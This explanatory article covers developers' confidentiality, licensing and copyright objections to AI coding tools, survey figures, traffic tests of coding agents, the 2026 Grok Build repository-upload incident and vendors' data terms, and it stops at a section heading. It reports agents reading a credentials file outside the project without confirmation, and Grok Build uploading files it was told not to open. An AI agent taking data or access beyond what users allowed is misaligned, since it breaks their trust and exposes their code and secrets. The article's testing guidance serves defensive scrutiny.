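# Why some developers refuse AI coding tools: source-code confidentiality, licensing and copyright

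## What AI coding tools do with code, and why some developers refuse them

An AI coding tool uses a language model to write, change or explain source code, the text of a program. A language model has learned from very large amounts of text, including code, to predict what comes next, and it produces its output by predicting one piece at a time. Early tools completed the line a developer was typing. Chat windows followed, and then coding agents, which open files, run commands and edit a whole project by themselves. In *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*, Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026) used the public issue tracker of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, to date these changes. Discussion there centred on completion in 2021 and 2022, widened to chat in 2023 and 2024, and has been mostly about agents since 2025.

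AI coding tools are now in common use. Of the programmers who use coding assistants or agents, 73% do so every day, according to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), a report by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow on its yearly survey of programmers.

Some developers, companies and open-source projects refuse the tools or allow them only under conditions. Many think the output is poor. Others have legal reasons: they fear that private source code will reach a vendor who keeps it or trains on it, that generated code copies someone else's licensed work, or that nobody can say who owns the result. The first fear is about what the tool sends to the vendor and the other two are about what comes back, so it helps to follow one request from the developer's machine to the vendor and back.

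### The path of a request

A developer at a payroll software company might ask a tool to fix a rounding error in the function that computes overtime pay. The tool in this example uses a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's or a cloud provider's computers.

A chat window or an agent sends a request from the developer's machine when the developer presses Enter. A completion tool usually sends one whenever the developer pauses typing, so a developer can make hundreds of requests a day without deciding to make any of them.

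A model can't fix a rounding error in an overtime function without seeing the function, so the tool sends context (code, file names and instructions) along with the developer's question. A completion tool typically sends the text before and after the cursor and perhaps some passages from other files. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI*, point out that web-based chat tools require users to supply more of the context by hand. An agent searches for context itself. It may open the overtime function, the tax tables that the function reads and the tests that check it, then run the tests and add the printed results to the context. One instruction therefore leads to a chain of requests, each of which usually includes much of what came before, because the model retains nothing between requests.

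The tool then sends the package to the vendor, normally over an encrypted connection. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the code on the way, but the vendor can still read it because the model usually needs unencrypted text. The vendor may also pass the request to a second company that runs the model.

There the model computes its reply. Answering a question about the payroll code doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, so it learns nothing lasting from the code. The tool then displays the reply or, in an agent's case, writes it into the file. The developer keeps, edits or discards it, and the tool may report that choice to the vendor as well. The prompt, the context, the suggestion and the user's response together make up interaction data.

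The contract and settings determine what happens to the interaction data. The vendor may delete it after answering, keep it for a fixed period to investigate faults and misuse, or keep it longer and train on it. Storing data after the answer is called retention. Zero data retention is a contract term under which the vendor stores no prompts or outputs after answering, subject to stated exceptions. A company can also avoid sending data to a vendor by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. Some of the developers Stalnaker and colleagues surveyed in early 2024 were already running models this way.

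### Sending, storing and training

A developer who complains that a tool "takes" code may mean that the tool sends it to the vendor, that the vendor stores it, or that the vendor trains on it. These are separate events with different consequences.

Sending exposes the code to the vendor while the tool produces an answer. That alone can be a problem if, say, the payroll company has promised a client not to show the client's code to anyone else. Storing leaves a copy on the vendor's systems, where an intruder or staff with access could read it, or a court could order its disclosure. Training uses the code to adjust the parameters of a later model. The particular danger here is memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data verbatim or nearly so. A stranger using the later model might receive a piece of the payroll code as a suggestion. Training is also the hardest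 to reverse. A vendor can delete a stored file, but as Stalnaker and colleagues observe, nobody has settled what it would mean to remove a work from training data, or how to do it.

Using a hosted model always means sending code to its vendor, but the vendor can answer a request without storing it, or store requests for a month and never train on them. A promise not to train therefore doesn't limit how long the vendor keeps the code, and even with zero data retention, the code still leaves the company.

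Developers' fears seem to centre on vendors training models on their data. For *Concerns beyond the accuracy of AI output*, Storer (2025) interviewed eight development professionals for about 90 minutes each on behalf of DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. The interviews covered any concerns they had about AI in their work beyond its accuracy, and whether they expected those concerns to come true. Five worried that vendors might train on their internal data and so leak it to other users, even though some of the five had enterprise licences whose terms ruled this out. One did not believe the terms, reasoning that everything depends on how a vendor words or rewords them.

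Storer thinks vendors of enterprise tools keep to their terms in good faith, but concedes that developers can hardly check this themselves. Google sells such a tool, so the reassurance comes from an interested party. The concession matters more, because developers can read the contract but cannot see what happens on the vendor's servers.

### What copyright protects and what licences require

Copyright applies to code much as it does to other writing. According to Stalnaker and colleagues, US law generally protects original code that exists in a fixed form, such as a file on a server. The laws of other countries, including those of the European Union, are similar. Protection starts when the programmer writes the code and doesn't require registration. The employer usually owns code written at work. The owner has the exclusive right to copy the code, make derivative works from it and distribute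 it, and can permit others to do the same.

Copyright covers how a program is written but not what it does, because the US statute excludes ideas, procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation. A competitor may write its own overtime calculator that follows the same rules and produces the same figures, but it may not copy the payroll company's code for it. Much everyday code is so short, or so constrained by its purpose, that a court would protect little of it. One developer in the survey said there are only so many ways to write a fetch request in JavaScript, which is a short instruction to load data from a server.

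Code on a public website still has an owner, unless it is in the public domain. An open-source licence gives everyone the owner's permission to use the code on certain conditions. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, allow almost any reuse, including in closed commercial products, as long as the copyright notice and licence text stay with the code. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, are stricter. Anyone who distributes a work derived from GPL code must license that work under the GPL too and make its source code available. If the payroll company copied a substantial GPL function into its product and sold the product, it would have to offer its customers the source code under the GPL or be in breach of the licence. If it only ran the program on its own machines, it would not have to publish anything, because these requirements apply only to distribution.

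Generated code can breach either kind of licence because it normally comes without an author's name, a notice or a licence. *DevLicOps* (2025), a proposal for managing coding assistants' licensing risks, treats output under restrictive open-source licences as the core problem, but a developer who pastes in MIT-licensed code without its notice also breaks a licence condition. US law also forbids removing or altering copyright management information, meaning the author names, notices and licence terms attached to a work. How far that rule applies to AI output is uncertain. In *Doe v. GitHub*, a lawsuit filed in November 2022, open-source programmers allege that GitHub's Copilot strips this information and produces near-identical copies of their code in breach of their licences.

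Ownership is a separate problem. If nobody holds the copyright in generated code, the payroll company cannot use copyright to stop a rival from copying it, and an open-source project has no copyright in it to license. Both would be worse off if somebody else held the copyright. One developer quoted in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) said, "It's unclear what the license of AI-generated code is".

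### How many developers worry

The best recent figure on confidentiality comes from the Standard C++ Foundation, a non-profit that supports the C++ programming language. It surveyed 1,434 people in the week from 21 April 2026 and asked, among many other things, what troubled them about AI tools. Masiero reports in *C++ Developers Use AI More Often, But Remain Skeptical* that 49.5% named data security. Concerns about quality were more common. Faulty output bothered 77.5%, almost 70% did not trust the answers in general, and about 51% found that the tools understood too little of the context. Cost was an issue for 37.4%.

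The share is probably as high as half partly because the C++ respondents could pick from a list. Stalnaker and colleagues, who surveyed 574 developers over six weeks from 21 January 2024, let respondents describe other legal problems they expected in their own words. Only 33 (6%) mentioned information leaks, and another 15 (3%) mentioned data privacy. The samples and dates also differ, so the gap alone is not a reliable measure, but it suggests that many developers will agree confidentiality is a problem when somebody mentions it, and far fewer will think of it unprompted.

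There is no comparable percentage for copied output. About half of the 554 respondents in the 2024 survey who knew AI coding tools agreed that the lawsuits then under way would lead to limits on the tools, but this is a forecast about the courts and only weak evidence of fear for their own code. In follow-up interviews with seven of the respondents, five thought legal enforcement unlikely. One said that a small organisation like theirs would not be the one that got sued. Two interviewees looked up generated code on sites such as GitHub or Stack Overflow to find where it came from and under which licence, and one of them noted that this cannot work for closed-source code.

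Evidence from the Visual Studio Code issue tracker is similar. Rumriankit and colleagues collected 43,806 issues from January 2021 to early June 2026 that mentioned AI terms, and sorted a sample by hand. Of the 169 sampled issues that passed their relevance filter, one (0.6%) was about licensing, while 49.1% were about bug fixing. But users go to an issue tracker to report that something has broken, and a developer who has refused the tool on legal grounds has no reason to post there.

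Respondents to the 2024 survey could choose more than one answer to a question about who owns the copyright in AI-generated code. Of the 554, 44% chose nobody, 36% the developer who wrote the prompt or that developer's employer, 28% the people whose work made up the training data and 9% the makers of the model. Three-quarters said they were confident or very confident in their answer, but fewer than half chose any one option, so many must have been confident and wrong, at least under any one country's law.

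Developers who use the tools do not seem very worried. Of the 497 respondents who had made AI part of their work, 11% always read a tool's terms of service in full and 26% never read them. Of the 445 whose organisations allowed AI at least in part, only 83 knew of any procedure for documenting its use. One interviewee did not worry about licensing because the legal department had approved the tools, which made it "kind of their problem".

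### How many refuse, and for what reasons

Developers who worry about AI coding tools should be counted separately from those who refuse to use them. Stack Overflow measured non-use twice in 2026, in a short poll reported in *Agents on a leash* (2026) and in its large yearly survey, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) gives the wording of the yearly survey's question, and Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) gives the share of users. The figure on C++ programmers comes from TechRadar's *Programmers are starting to trust AI more*.

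| Survey | Date and sample | Question about use | Share not using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker and colleagues | Six weeks from 21 January 2024; 574 developers, of whom 554 knew the tools | Whether they had made AI tools part of their development work (paraphrase) | 10% of the 554 |
| Stack Overflow, poll | April 2026 | "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?" | 21% used neither agents nor other AI |
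| Standard C++ Foundation, in TechRadar | One week from 21 April 2026; 1,434 respondents | How often they used AI to write code (paraphrase) | 28% never, 14% rarely |
| Stack Overflow, yearly survey | Seven weeks in 2026; 30,903 responses | "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?" | 17% (83% used at least one tool) |

So between a tenth and a little over a quarter of respondents don't use AI, depending on who was asked and what the question covered. The C++ figure covers only writing code, and some of that 28% may use AI to search documentation or explain an error message. None of the samples is random. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to answer. That could distort the result in either direction, since people who now ask an AI tool their questions have less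 reason to visit the site.

In the C++ survey, about half of the respondents had concerns about data security, and 28% never wrote code with AI. Even if every non-user shared those concerns, more than a fifth of all respondents would have been worried but used the tools anyway, assuming that much the same people answered both questions. The true share is probably larger, because some non-users will have had other reasons for not using AI.

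Stack Overflow's figures don't include non-users' reasons, but Stalnaker and colleagues asked for them. Of their 57 non-users, eight cited legal risk and six were reluctant to send sensitive information to a remote server. Eight preferred to work without AI, six saw no real use for it, six had employers who restricted their use, and five had little trust in the tools. Legal risk and confidentiality therefore account for at most 14 of the 57, about a quarter, and about 2.5% of all respondents who knew the tools.

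These numbers are small, and the sample was bound to contain few refusers. The researchers wrote to 30,659 people whose GitHub accounts showed an interest in AI code-generation projects, and they acknowledge that this method may under-represent developers who rarely or never use AI. The answers also date from early 2024, when only three respondents mentioned using agents. An agent reads far more of a project than a completion tool does, so the objection to sending sensitive code, which six respondents raised, might be more common today. Nobody appears to have repeated the question on a larger scale. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, reviewed 35 user surveys from 2023 to 2025 and found that most dealt with immediate productivity or single tasks.

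The C++ survey comes closest to an update. Respondents could write in their own obstacles, and the Standard C++ Foundation's *Results summary* (2026) lists policy and security constraints among the dominant ones, along with ethical and environmental objections and distrust of the output. Some respondents could not use cloud-based AI at all because of employer policy, privacy and intellectual property concerns, or air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. A language model wrote the summary, which gives no counts. The individual answers went to the C++ standards committee and to vendors of C++ products, according to the summary.

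Legal reasons matter more when an employer makes the decision. In the 2024 survey, 32 developers said their organisation did not permit AI for coding. Twelve attributed this to the risk to sensitive or proprietary information, ten to the legal implications, four to their employer's slowness to adopt new technology, and three to insecure code. The first two reasons may overlap, since a leak of proprietary code is also a legal matter. All of these are the developers' own explanations for the ban, as employers were not asked.

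## Finding out what code leaves the developer's machine

Developers can record what their computers send to a vendor's servers, though they cannot inspect the servers themselves. These recordings show that most tools send the files they work on, along with a lot of surrounding detail. In July 2026, one recording showed that Grok Build, a tool from Elon Musk's company xAI, was uploading entire projects, including files it did not need.

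### What tools send in ordinary use

For *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, Pye recorded the traffic of seven tools between July and September 2025. Pye gave each tool the same tasks on a small Flappy Bird game written in Python, such as completing a line, adding a leaderboard and running the tests. Each tool was also asked to list the contents of a file of Amazon cloud credentials outside the project folder.

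| Tool | What its requests contained | When asked for the credentials file |
|---|---|---|
| Junie (in PyCharm) | Earlier prompts and replies, paths of recently viewed files, the current file, all changes made in the session | Read it after confirmation |
| Gemini CLI | Whole chat history, project path and file structure, any file the agent had read | Did not read it |
| Codex CLI | One fairly small request per prompt or action, with little repetition | Read it without confirmation |
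| Claude Code | Whole history of prompts, actions and to-do lists | Read it after confirmation on most runs |
| Zed | Whole history; for completions, the open file and recent changes to other files | Read it without confirmation, then showed a warning |
| Copilot (in VS Code) | Whole history, repository name, owner and branch; for completions, the current class and one other file | Did not read it |
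| Cursor | Prompts and model output; separately, whole project files and later changes to them | Read it after confirmation |

These versions are more than a year old, and Pye did the work for Chaser Systems, which sells a firewall to control such traffic. The general pattern follows from how agents work, though, and has probably not changed much. Zed's requests grew from about 50 KB to more than 200 KB in a session because each one repeated the earlier conversation. If an agent opens a file early in a session, it can therefore send that file many times.

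Agents also send command output and file names. In one request that Pye reproduces, Junie sent a folder listing and the full path of the open file, which included the user's account name. If the payroll company names folders after its clients, an agent could disclose their names without opening any files in those folders.

Most tools also send telemetry, which is data about how people use the tool, such as which features they use, how long a reply takes and whether they accept a suggestion. With its default settings, Claude Code made almost a thousand telemetry requests in one run, totalling about 2.4 MB, most of it identifiers and other metadata. Opting out did not always work. Copilot still contacted three telemetry addresses after Pye had switched telemetry off, although the requests to two of them contained only a client identifier and version details. Pye blocked the telemetry addresses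 of five tools, and all five remained usable.

Cursor uploaded project files even in its Privacy Mode. In *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Gergely describes a more careful design, in which Cursor indexes the code on the user's machine, sends only embeddings (lists of numbers that represent passages of code) and stores none of the code on its server. But Pye's capture contains the readable text of a source file, so more than embeddings left the machine. The capture can't show whether Cursor stored that file.

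### How a team can test a tool

A team can run a similar test before it uses a tool on real code. It first needs a test repository, which is a project folder plus the record of every saved change kept by the version-control program Git. The payroll company might fill one with invented code and put a fake database password in a settings file, a second fake secret in a file that no task requires, and a third in a file that it commits (saves to the Git record) and then deletes. Each secret should contain a unique string, so that if one appears in the traffic, the team knows which file it came from.

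The team then routes the tool's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays it to and from the internet and keeps a copy. Because the tool encrypts its traffic, the team has to install the proxy's certificate on the test machine and set the tool to trust it. The proxy can then decrypt each request and record its destination, size and contents.

The last step is to compare the traffic with what the task needed. A request to fix an overtime function justifies sending that function and perhaps the tax tables it reads. A prompt that needs no files is the easiest to judge, because any project file in the traffic is unnecessary.

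Pye found that some parts of the editors ignored the proxy settings, so he ran each tool in an isolated environment that could reach the internet only through the proxy. A plain-text search for the markers can also miss files, because a tool may compress or encode them before sending them. Pye could not make sense of much of Cursor's traffic for this reason. Finding a marker proves that the file left the machine, but a file may have left even if the search finds none.

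### The Grok Build capture

Grok Build is a coding agent that runs in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands. Its maker, xAI, is now part of SpaceX and also calls itself SpaceXAI. SpaceX bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November 2026, so the name could now mean either product (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). The terminal tool now uses the software that runs Cursor's agents (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026), so the findings from July may not hold for the current version.

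Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July 2026, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab published *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, a test of version 0.2.93 of the tool on a Mac with an ordinary consumer login. The test found that the tool sent the conversation with the model through one channel and uploaded files to storage through another (cereblab, 2026).

The first channel worked much as it does in other agents. When Grok Build read a file, it sent the contents to xAI. It sent a settings file without removing the fake API key (a password that one program uses to access another) and fake database password inside. It also uploaded both to storage in an archive of the session. When cereblab told the agent not to open a certain file, that file's marker did not appear in the conversation with the model.

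The storage channel, by contrast, carried a file that Grok Build had been told not to open. cereblab planted a uniquely marked file in a real project and told Grok Build: "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." Grok Build still uploaded a Git bundle, a single file that holds a repository and its history, and xAI's server accepted it. cereblab extracted the bundle from the recorded traffic and restored the project with Git's ordinary clone command. The restored copy contained the marked file, with its marker intact, and every earlier commit. A test on a second, unrelated project gave the same result.

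The program around the model ran the upload, separately from the model itself. An instruction in a prompt reaches the model but doesn't affect what the rest of the program does, so the recording doesn't show that the model disobeyed.

To see whether there was a size limit, cereblab ran the tool on a repository of about 12 GB of random files, which the model never read. The recording contains 73 chunks of about 75 MB each:

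- Storage channel: 73 × 75.0 MB ≈ 5,476 MB, or 5.10 GiB (1 GiB is 1,073,741,824 bytes).
- Model channel: 196,705 bytes in five requests, or about 192 KB.
- Ratio: 5,476,083,317 ÷ 196,705 ≈ 27,800.

Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* gives the ratio as 26,000, apparently because it divided the rounded figures. Neither number is much use for other projects, since the ratio rises with the size of the repository. The ratio does rule out the innocent explanation that the files were sent to the model as part of the conversation, because 192 KB of conversation cannot have carried gigabytes of files. The uploads also continued after the account reached its free usage limit and the server began rejecting requests to the model.

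For a small project, the amount of data sent would not have revealed the upload. The bundle from the "OK" test would have been easy to overlook without the planted marker, because it was only about 152 KB, and in Pye's tests a single ordinary request from Claude Code was often larger than that.

cereblab had at first concluded that the large uploads were failing, because a measurement of a single process found less than 1 MB of outgoing traffic. That measurement missed a separate process that handled uploads, and transfers that went straight to Google's servers, where xAI rented storage. cereblab withdrew the claim after recording the traffic itself.

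Other users found signs of the same behaviour. Under cereblab's report, the commenter wetlink described a log from a second machine running the identical program, in which Grok Build had queued 339 uploads from four repositories. One session had treated the user's entire home directory as the project. The log doesn't prove that the uploads were completed, but it makes a fault on cereblab's machine an unlikely explanation. The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* reports that two more users said their logs appeared to show uploads of private repositories.

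The recording proves that the code left the machine and that xAI's server accepted it. There is also strong evidence that the code reached a storage bucket, because the bucket's name appears in both the program and a file it prepared for upload. The evidence doesn't show whether anyone at xAI looked at the code or trained a model on it, because users can't see what happened afterwards. cereblab stopped the 12 GB run partway, so a complete upload of that size remains unproven, and kept no logs of the runs on smaller random repositories.

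cereblab turned off "Improve the model", the obvious setting for preventing the upload, but Grok Build still uploaded the whole repository. The setting governs training, and the server's reply to the tool still listed uploads as enabled. A developer who had opted out of training could reasonably have thought that the code was staying on their machine.

### How xAI responded

The uploads stopped on Monday 13 July because xAI turned them off from its server. cereblab was still running the same version. Six new tests produced no storage uploads, and the server now returned a setting named `disable_codebase_upload` with the value "true". The Hacker News reported that another developer received the same setting, so the change was not limited to one account.

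Publicly, xAI pointed users to a different control. It said it never kept code from teams with zero data retention, and that everyone else could run the command `/privacy` to turn off retention and delete data already collected. cereblab tested the command and found that it controls what xAI keeps but doesn't block what the tool sends. CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端* (2026) also quotes cereblab's objection that uploading should be off by default, so that developers don't have to opt out to keep their code off someone else's servers.

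Musk then promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* notes that no independent audit has confirmed the deletion. According to Axios, it also remained unclear how many users the uploads affected, how long xAI stored the data and whether anyone accessed it.

On 15 July xAI released the tool's source code under a permissive licence. In the announcement, quoted in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026), the company said that it had respected users' choice when they disabled data upload, and that it had turned off default retention for everyone from 12 July. The first statement is hard to reconcile with cereblab's result unless it refers to a different setting. In the tool's local configuration file, wetlink found such a setting, which blocked uploads of the whole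 repository, but users would have had to know about the uploads to look for it.

Publishing the source makes the tool easier to check. Willison found remnants of the upload code, apparently disabled, and a function for uploading session data that now only returns an error. But a user who downloads the finished program has to trust that xAI built it from the published code. This matters because an analysis of version 0.2.99, which The Hacker News cites, found the upload code still in the program, disabled only by a setting on the server.

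The incident also shows a limit of traffic tests. xAI changed the tool's behaviour overnight without changing the program on the user's machine, and a vendor could make the opposite change just as quietly. A clean result holds only for the version, account and day tested, so a company that relies on such tests has to repeat them.

### Tests of rival tools

The few comparable tests suggest that Grok Build was unusual. cereblab ran a similar capture on Claude Code and Codex, and neither sent a repository bundle. Gemini's tool sent none while idle, but it reached a usage limit before finishing a realistic task, so The Hacker News rightly treats that result as incomplete.

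The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) repeated the test in October with newer versions of the same three tools. It ran each tool three times and searched the traffic for markers from four places in the test project and for the signature of a Git bundle. It found neither in any of the nine runs. The largest transmission outside the model channel was about 400 KB of usage statistics from Codex, containing the names of measurements but no file contents.

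That is mildly reassuring, but the test used one prompt, one machine and default settings. The prompt asked for no files, so the test doesn't show how much a tool sends during real work. The Stochastic Parrot is also a machine-run site that lists Claude Opus 5 as its judge, and the same company makes that model and Claude Code. No comparable recent test appears to cover Copilot or Cursor, and Pye's results from 2025 are too old to substitute for one.

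### Secrets, exclusion settings and rotation

Uploading a whole repository is especially risky because repositories often contain passwords and keys. Developers tend to keep these in a settings file named `.env` and sometimes commit it by mistake. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a technical staff member at the AI company xAI had exposed a key in a GitHub repository, giving access to several unreleased Grok models.

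Deleting a committed file doesn't remove it from the repository's history. If the payroll company committed a database password two years ago and deleted it the next day, the password is still in the old commit, and a Git bundle with the full history will contain it.

Git's `.gitignore` file lists files that Git should leave out of new commits. An ignored file that was never committed would have stayed out of Grok Build's bundle, as The Hacker News explains. But `.gitignore` doesn't stop an agent from opening a file. If an agent reads an ignored `.env` file during a task, the contents can go to the vendor as context. cereblab did not test whether Grok Build also uploaded ignored files by another route. It may have, since the log from the home directory lists compressed archives of the code, which need not follow Git's rules.

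Some tools let a team list files that the agent may not read, but the list may not cover every way of reaching their contents. If it blocks the tool's file reader but not the terminal, the agent may still print a listed file with a command. A failed test can also put a password into its error message, which then becomes part of the agent's context. The limits of a built-in sandbox can also be unclear. Pye describes Codex's sandbox as confining the agent to the project folder, yet Codex read the credentials file outside that folder without asking.

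Settings can also override one another. wetlink first reported that two of Grok Build's privacy settings had no effect, then withdrew the claim after discovering that environment variables, which are set outside the tool, had overridden the configuration file. wetlink also warned that automatic updates could change what the settings do, and published a script for checking them after each update.

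Keeping real secrets where the agent cannot reach them is safer. A developer can run the agent under a separate account or in a container, an isolated environment that holds only the project, and give it fake or short-lived credentials. Blocking network addresses adds some protection against telemetry, but it would have worked poorly against Grok Build, which sent most of the recorded uploads to the same address as its model requests. Blocking that address would have disabled the tool, so a company would have needed a proxy that could decrypt the traffic and distinguish the uploads from the model requests.

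After an exposure, the developer should rotate every credential that may have left the machine (create a new one, switch the programs that use it and disable the old one). For Grok Build users, The Hacker News says this includes any credential in a file the agent read, a file Git tracked or anywhere in the Git history, even if it was later deleted. Those who ran the tool in their home directory have more to replace. Willison quotes one user who reported seeing it upload SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and a password manager's database.

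Keys still need to be rotated despite Musk's promise of deletion, because someone may have copied one before xAI erased it. A new password makes the old one useless to whoever has it. The payroll company can't protect its overtime code this way, so the code's confidentiality depends on what xAI did with the upload and whether the deletion was complete.

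## Reading what the vendor may keep, train on and pass on

A traffic recording can show what a tool sends to the vendor, but not what the vendor does with it afterwards. For that, a customer has to rely on the vendor's written promises, which are usually spread over several documents. These include the terms of service and a privacy statement, and may also include a separate agreement for companies and a blog post or FAQ that explains the rest in less formal language. Before the payroll company lets its developers use a tool, somebody has to read all of these and find out whether the vendor trains on the data, how long it keeps the data, who can read it, who else receives it, and whether the vendor can change the terms.

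### Five questions for the contract

GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts code and sells Copilot, rewrote its terms in April 2026. The new terms are a useful example because they cover all five questions, though sometimes in places where a reader would not look.

Whether a vendor trains on the data usually depends on the customer's plan. Under GitHub's terms of service, in effect since 27 April 2026, individual users give the company a licence to train on what they put into its AI features unless they opt out. Customers with a GitHub Customer Agreement or a volume licence are exempt. A vendor may also treat a right to "improve the service" as permission to train, so searching a contract for the word "train" can miss it.

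Vendors are often vague about how long they store data. In its privacy statement, GitHub (2026) says it keeps personal data while the account is active and as long as it needs to for contracts, legal duties and disputes, so a company has no fixed deletion date to plan around. In its terms, GitHub does promise to delete the contents of a closed account's repositories within 90 days, except for what it must keep by law and what may remain in encrypted backups.

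GitHub's staff may open a private repository without the owner's consent for security reasons, to scan for malware and known vulnerabilities, to help the owner with a support request, to meet legal obligations, or "to maintain the integrity of the Service". The last reason could cover a lot. GitHub promises to treat the contents as confidential and, with some exceptions, to tell the owner about such access.

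Under its privacy statement, GitHub may also share personal data with Microsoft and its other affiliates (companies under common ownership), contractors, courts and police, and the parties to a sale or merger. The statement covers only personal data, but that includes personal data inside code, such as a real employee's name in one of the payroll company's test files.

Finally, GitHub can change the terms at any time. It must give 30 days' notice of material changes, but it can do so by posting on its website, and anyone who keeps using the service after that is treated as having agreed to them. Only a company that negotiates its own contract, rather than clicking "accept", can ask for better terms.

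### How five vendors' terms compare

The GitHub entries below reflect its 2026 documents, except for the business retention periods, which come from an undated Microsoft page. The entries for the other four vendors describe their published terms from 2025. A company should check the vendors' current pages before relying on these entries, especially for Cursor, which has since changed owner.

| Vendor and tools | Training on individual plans | Storage on individual plans | Business plans | Terms as of |
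|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (Copilot) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Up to five years for interaction data, according to a press report | No training. Prompts from the editor not stored, usage data kept for two years | April 2026 |
| Anthropic (Claude, Claude Code) | User decides; the switch was preset to "on" when Anthropic introduced it | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise generally 30 days | No training by default. Generally 30 days for the API; zero data retention by agreement | August 2025 |
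| OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes a chat, then normally up to 30 days | No training by default. API logs generally kept for up to 30 days; zero data retention on approval | 2025 |
| Google (Gemini Code Assist) | Yes, unless the user opts out; human reviewers may read samples | Up to 18 months for reviewed samples | No training without permission | 2025 |
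| Cursor, now Grok Build | Yes, unless the user turns on Privacy Mode | Cursor may store code if Privacy Mode is off | No training in Privacy Mode, which is on by default for teams | 2025, before the sale to SpaceX |

An API, in this table, is a connection through which a company's own software sends requests straight to the model.

Consumers still seem to have to opt out if they don't want AI companies to train on their data. This was the case in late September for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, according to *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026). The guide covers chat assistants, though, and a coding tool from the same vendor may have its own terms.

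Copilot Pro+, Claude Max and ChatGPT Pro are paid plans, but they fall under their vendors' terms for individuals, not businesses. Business customers probably get better terms because they have lawyers and would otherwise buy from another vendor.

Under Anthropic's terms, a Claude user who allows training also extends the storage period from 30 days to five years, so one setting controls both training and storage. With most other vendors, the user has to look up the two separately.

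### GitHub's change of April 2026

Until March 2026, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026), GitHub stated that it did not use data from any Copilot plan for training. On 25 March it announced that from 24 April it would train on interaction data from the individual plans, Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+, unless the user opted out. Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* also includes the newer Max plan. Business and Enterprise plans are exempt, and heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports that students and teachers with a free Pro plan are too.

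In its announcement, GitHub listed what it may collect:

- prompts, and the code that the model sees with them
- code around the cursor
- suggestions that the user accepted or changed
- comments and documentation
- file names, the structure of the repository and how the user moves around in it
- use of Copilot's features, and ratings of its suggestions.

Users can opt out in their account settings, and anyone who had already refused to let GitHub use this data for product improvement remains opted out. For everyone else, opting out applies only from the day they do it, and the terms contain no promise to remove earlier data from training. A developer who found the setting in June may therefore have contributed about two months of work.

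GitHub bases its case for the change on an internal trial. It built its first models from public data and hand-written samples. After it added interaction data from Microsoft employees, developers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. GitHub argues that data from more people would improve the models for a wider range of tasks, and points out that Microsoft, Anthropic and the toolmaker JetBrains have similar terms.

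GitHub's claim that the data helps is believable, although GitHub published no figures with it, and a higher acceptance rate does not prove that the accepted code was better. But the trial does not justify treating silence as consent, since an opt-in would also have produced data, though less of it.

Most of the anger was about the default. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, vmg12 called automatic enrolment absurd in *If you don't opt out by Apr 24 GitHub will train*, which had 503 points within about an hour. TechSpot also reported plenty of irritation among individual subscribers. A commenter called kepano repeated a prediction from 2023 that any company able to read its users' data will eventually rewrite its terms to train on it, because the incentives are too strong. The prediction fits what GitHub did to individuals but has not come true for its business customers, so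 the incentive to keep a paying company can evidently be stronger.

GitHub says in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* that it uses filters to detect and remove sensitive data, and that it removes identifying details where possible. Filters of this kind are good at catching data with a recognisable form, such as passwords and email addresses. They would probably miss the payroll company's method for calculating overtime, because it has no such form.

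GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, but it has promised not to give it to outside AI companies or other independent service providers. It may still hire service providers to help with training, on condition that they use the data only for GitHub, according to its FAQ as quoted in a copy of an article from The New Stack on letscooking.netlify.app. The five-year storage period in the table comes from the same article.

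### Code at rest and code in use

vmg12's headline warned that GitHub would "train on your private repos". GitHub denies this, and the disagreement comes down to the phrase "at rest".

GitHub has promised not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the copies stored on its servers. But when a developer uses Copilot on a project, GitHub treats the parts that the tool sends to the model as interaction data and may train on them, even though the same lines are also in the private repository. If a developer at the payroll company who is on an individual plan asks Copilot about the overtime function, GitHub may train on that function and the tax tables sent with it, but not on the thousands of files that nobody opened.

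The distinction protects most of a project when a developer uses only occasional completion, but much less when the tool is an agent. After some months of an agent's work, a large part of the repository may have passed through Copilot, and the terms define input broadly enough to include "code in your workspace".

The contract is also a little less reassuring than the announcement. GitHub announced without qualification that it does not use private repository content at rest to train AI models. In the terms, it promises not to use private repositories "to develop or improve the Service", meaning GitHub's own products, except for what a user supplies to an AI feature. Another clause gives GitHub and its affiliates a broad licence over everything users upload, including for training the affiliates' models. The confidentiality clause and the announcement both suggest that GitHub does not mean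 to apply this licence to private code, but a cautious lawyer would want that stated as plainly in the contract as in the announcement.

The opt-out covers Copilot's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't stop GitHub from training on code in a user's public repositories.

### A personal account on an employer's code

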